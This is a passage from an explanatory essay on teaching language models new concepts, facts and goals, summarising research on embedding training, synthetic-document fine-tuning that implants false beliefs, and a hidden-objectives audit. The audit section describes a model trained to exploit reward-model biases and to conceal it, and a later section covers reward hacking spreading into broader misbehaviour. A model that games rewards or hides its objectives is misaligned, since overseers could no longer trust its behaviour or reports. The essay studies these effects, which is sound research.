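One of their concepts was recasting, in which a teacher corrects a pupil's sentence by repeating it in the right form. Eight definitions were enough for the new word to have an effect. The model recast 23 per cent of the sentences that contained errors when it had no instruction to correct mistakes, and 62 per cent when its instructions included the new word. Putting all eight definitions in the prompt raised this to 94 per cent, but the model then also "corrected" 90 per cent of the sentences that had no errors, compared with 54 per cent for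 the new word.

A second test showed the limit of this training. Sastre and Rosá trained one word on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the Austral Tower, an invented landmark in Montevideo. The first word let the model answer questions about who built the Eiffel Tower and where it stands, since the model had already learned these facts. From the second word, the model learned that the Austral Tower is a famous tower associated with Montevideo. It could make jokes and analogies about the tower, but it often made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article.

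The vector's size may be part of the reason, but probably not all of it. Sastre and Rosá cite work that compressed 1,568 tokens (words or pieces of words) into a single vector, from which a frozen model reproduced the text exactly. But reciting a text is different from answering questions about it, and the article about the tower was much longer. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) describes the constraint more generally. A frozen model is a fixed function from embeddings to predictions, so learning a new word means using the model's existing embeddings to build a new one that produces the desired predictions. If no such embedding exists, training on that word alone won't help.

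### Facts the model has never seen

Teaching a model many new facts therefore usually means changing its weights, which can damage what it already knows, just as fine-tuning on force vectors damaged the approximate force in the orbit model. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) fine-tuned a language model to answer questions and varied the share of examples that contained facts new to it. The model learned the new facts much more slowly than examples that agreed with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, it became more likely to hallucinate, meaning that it stated false things as facts, in proportion to the number of new facts learned.

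A model can also lose old knowledge before it has learned the new concept, which makes the problem worse. In the experiments in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), fine-tuning a model on new individuals quickly reduced its accuracy about those it already knew, while it learned about the new ones slowly. Mixing old facts into the new data helped only partly.

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) links the damage to similarity between new and old names. After learning that "Bergadena", an invented name that sounds like a city, is in Greece, a model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Learning many facts of the same kind about names such as "Loc_fcfb42" did not have this effect. The paper proposes self-distillation, which also trains the model to match its own earlier predictions and so helps it keep what it knew. Giving a new category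 a name unlike any existing one might also prevent the damage, though this experiment used only places.

### Forty thousand documents about one fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested synthetic document fine-tuning, a method that resembles the way models learn most of their facts. They wrote several paragraphs about an imagined world in which a certain claim is true, including the claim's background and consequences. A language model then expanded these paragraphs into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

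The 24 claims used in training were false, which makes it easier to tell whether the training worked. One was that bakers should bake cakes at 450 °F (232 °C), when the usual temperature is 350 °F (177 °C). Others described recent events that never happened and an inverse-cube law of gravity.

The documents averaged 500 tokens, so each claim took 20 million tokens of text, which cost about $80 to generate. A cheaper model could have written them for about $16. The model usually came to believe a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, which cost $4 to $20 at the higher price. Nearly all the information was in the original paragraphs, so the claim's description length stayed small. The extra text connected the claim to the rest of what the model knew. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of the original paragraphs answered direct questions about the claim just as well, but applied the claim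 much less in indirect reasoning. The apparent authority of the sources made little difference.

### How deeply the facts take hold

Slocum and colleagues wanted to know whether the model only repeated a claim or treated it as knowledge. They checked this in three ways:

- Use: whether the claim affects related tasks, for example whether a model that has learned the false baking temperature uses it when writing code for a smart oven.
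- Resistance: whether the claim survives instructions to think from first principles, or four rounds of argument with another model.
- Representation: whether probes that separate true from false statements classify the claim as true.

Synthetic documents did well on all three for most claims. Stating the claim persuasively in a prompt also got the model to use it, but the model often gave it up in an argument. Editing particular associations inside the network did badly throughout.

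The least plausible claims remained fragile. The model that had learned the inverse-cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but it could identify the law as false when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated it, so it evidently still had its original knowledge of gravity.

Facts about events after the model's original training are the closest match to a missing variable, because the model has nothing to unlearn. To test these more strictly, the researchers trained probes on a mixture of true and false claims to find any single direction in the model's internal numbers that separated them. The probes caught most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the original training, along with three of the five about earlier events. But many of these claims had seemed plausible to the model before any training, so this test may make adding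 a new fact look easier than it usually is.

The training also made the model bring up its new fact when nobody had asked about it. For example, a model that had learned a false claim about the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked what to consider when choosing a career in health policy. Adding the web pages to the training data reduced this habit. So did putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document, which led the model to associate the topic with the marker. Neither measure removed the habit completely. An agent with a new goal might similarly pay too much attention to it, even in situations that don't affect the goal.

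Two papers look for other ways to add facts. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to trust facts stated in its prompt. The training used 200 to 500 documents for each of many facts, with each fact stated in the prompt. This worked better than an ordinary prompt, but under repeated pushback the model's beliefs were weaker than those of 25 other models, each trained on 10,000 documents about a single fact. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) proposes training an earlier version of a model on the documents and then transferring the resulting change in weights to the finished model. The documents resemble the text that the earlier version was trained on, and the finished model has since learned to hold conversations.

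### From facts to a goal

A model can know a fact without having a goal that involves it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic taught a model about things it had never encountered, then trained it to pursue a goal about them.

The goal concerned reward models, networks that score a language model's answers during training in place of human raters. A reward model can have biases, which are features that earn a high score whether or not they improve the answer. The researchers invented 52 such biases. One was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even in dishes where it doesn't belong. They installed the goal in stages:

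1. They trained the model on synthetic documents that presented all 52 invented biases as facts about reward models.
2. They trained it to exploit 47 of the biases in its own answers.
3. They trained it not to reveal that it was doing so.

The second stage of training did not involve the other five biases, but the model exploited them too. It knew of these five only from the documents, so Marks and colleagues concluded that it had learned to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

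This resembles the indirect goal of keeping the level of whatever "radon" refers to low. A goal stated in terms of what reward models prefer can cover a new preference as soon as the model learns of it, without further rewards. If the model had only picked up 47 separate habits, they would not have covered the remaining five preferences.

But five biases is a small sample. A model might also imitate behaviour that it has only read about, so the five are evidence of a general goal only if the model displays them more often than it would after reading the documents alone. All 52 biases had the same form, a feature that earns a high score when it appears in a certain kind of answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether a taught goal would extend to a very different kind of case.

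*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the role of the documents. The study used about 56,000 documents totalling some 200 million tokens, about ten times as many as Slocum and colleagues used per claim. The documents presented reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring) as compatible with good behaviour, because it helps developers find and fix the flaws. They were meant to prevent a known problem in which a model that learns to reward hack also begins to misbehave in unrelated ways, but they did not prevent it.

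The two results are compatible because the documents served different purposes. In the Anthropic experiment, they supplied facts about reward models, which the model could use to earn rewards. In the later experiment, they were meant to change how the model interpreted its own conduct. Slocum and colleagues had warned that they tested isolated facts, not beliefs about values. It may be easier to teach a model what a goal refers to than to control what else it learns while being trained towards that goal.

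*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* uses an invented word for the same problem. The researchers first train the model to associate the word with an unwanted trait. They then use the word as the entire instruction during fine-tuning and remove it before people use the model. The idea is that fine-tuning will build less of the trait into the weights if the instruction already elicits it.

### What the three prices leave out

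| What engineers add | What they train | Data | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A word for something the model can compute | One embedding | A few photographs, eight definitions or about 2,000 example answers | Stores new details unreliably |
| A new fact | Many weights | 2,000 to 40,000 generated documents, costing up to about $80 | Fragile if it contradicts basic knowledge, and comes up unprompted |
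| A goal about new facts | Many weights, in several stages | Documents about 52 biases, then training on 47 of them | May not extend to different cases |

These prices are low. If the documents for each bias cost as much as those for one of Slocum and colleagues' claims, the documents for all 52 biases would cost about $4,200, not counting the computation for training. The figures come from different models and tests, so they are only rough estimates.

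They also depend on two things that engineers may not have. One is a model that can learn from text. The household robot's model learned from recordings and can't process text, so a thousand articles about cracked mugs wouldn't help it. Its makers would need to use labelled recordings or connect it to a model that can process text.

Teaching a model a fact through documents also requires someone who can state the fact. Documents could teach a language model that radon is a radioactive gas, that it seeps into cellars from the ground and that ventilation reduces it. The model could then work out that it needs a detector. But no document states how much radon is in this householder's cellar tonight, and a generator asked to write 40,000 articles about it would have to invent the number. Training on those articles would lead the model to treat the invented number as true, and if the number was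 plausible, the model might defend it in an argument.

An arbitrary list has a similar problem, because the makers would have to write about each of the million objects in the warehouse. Keeping the list in a file for the planner to read would take far less work.

These methods help least when nobody has the concept yet. Suppose the householder sneezes in some rooms and not in others, and wants the robot to remove whatever causes it. Engineers could use recordings of her sneezes to train a new word for the sneezing, but they couldn't train one for the cause, because no model represents it and no text describes it. Someone would first have to sample the air in each room, compare the samples with her symptoms and test the possible causes one at a time. An agent rewarded for stopping the sneezing would need the same samples and tests.
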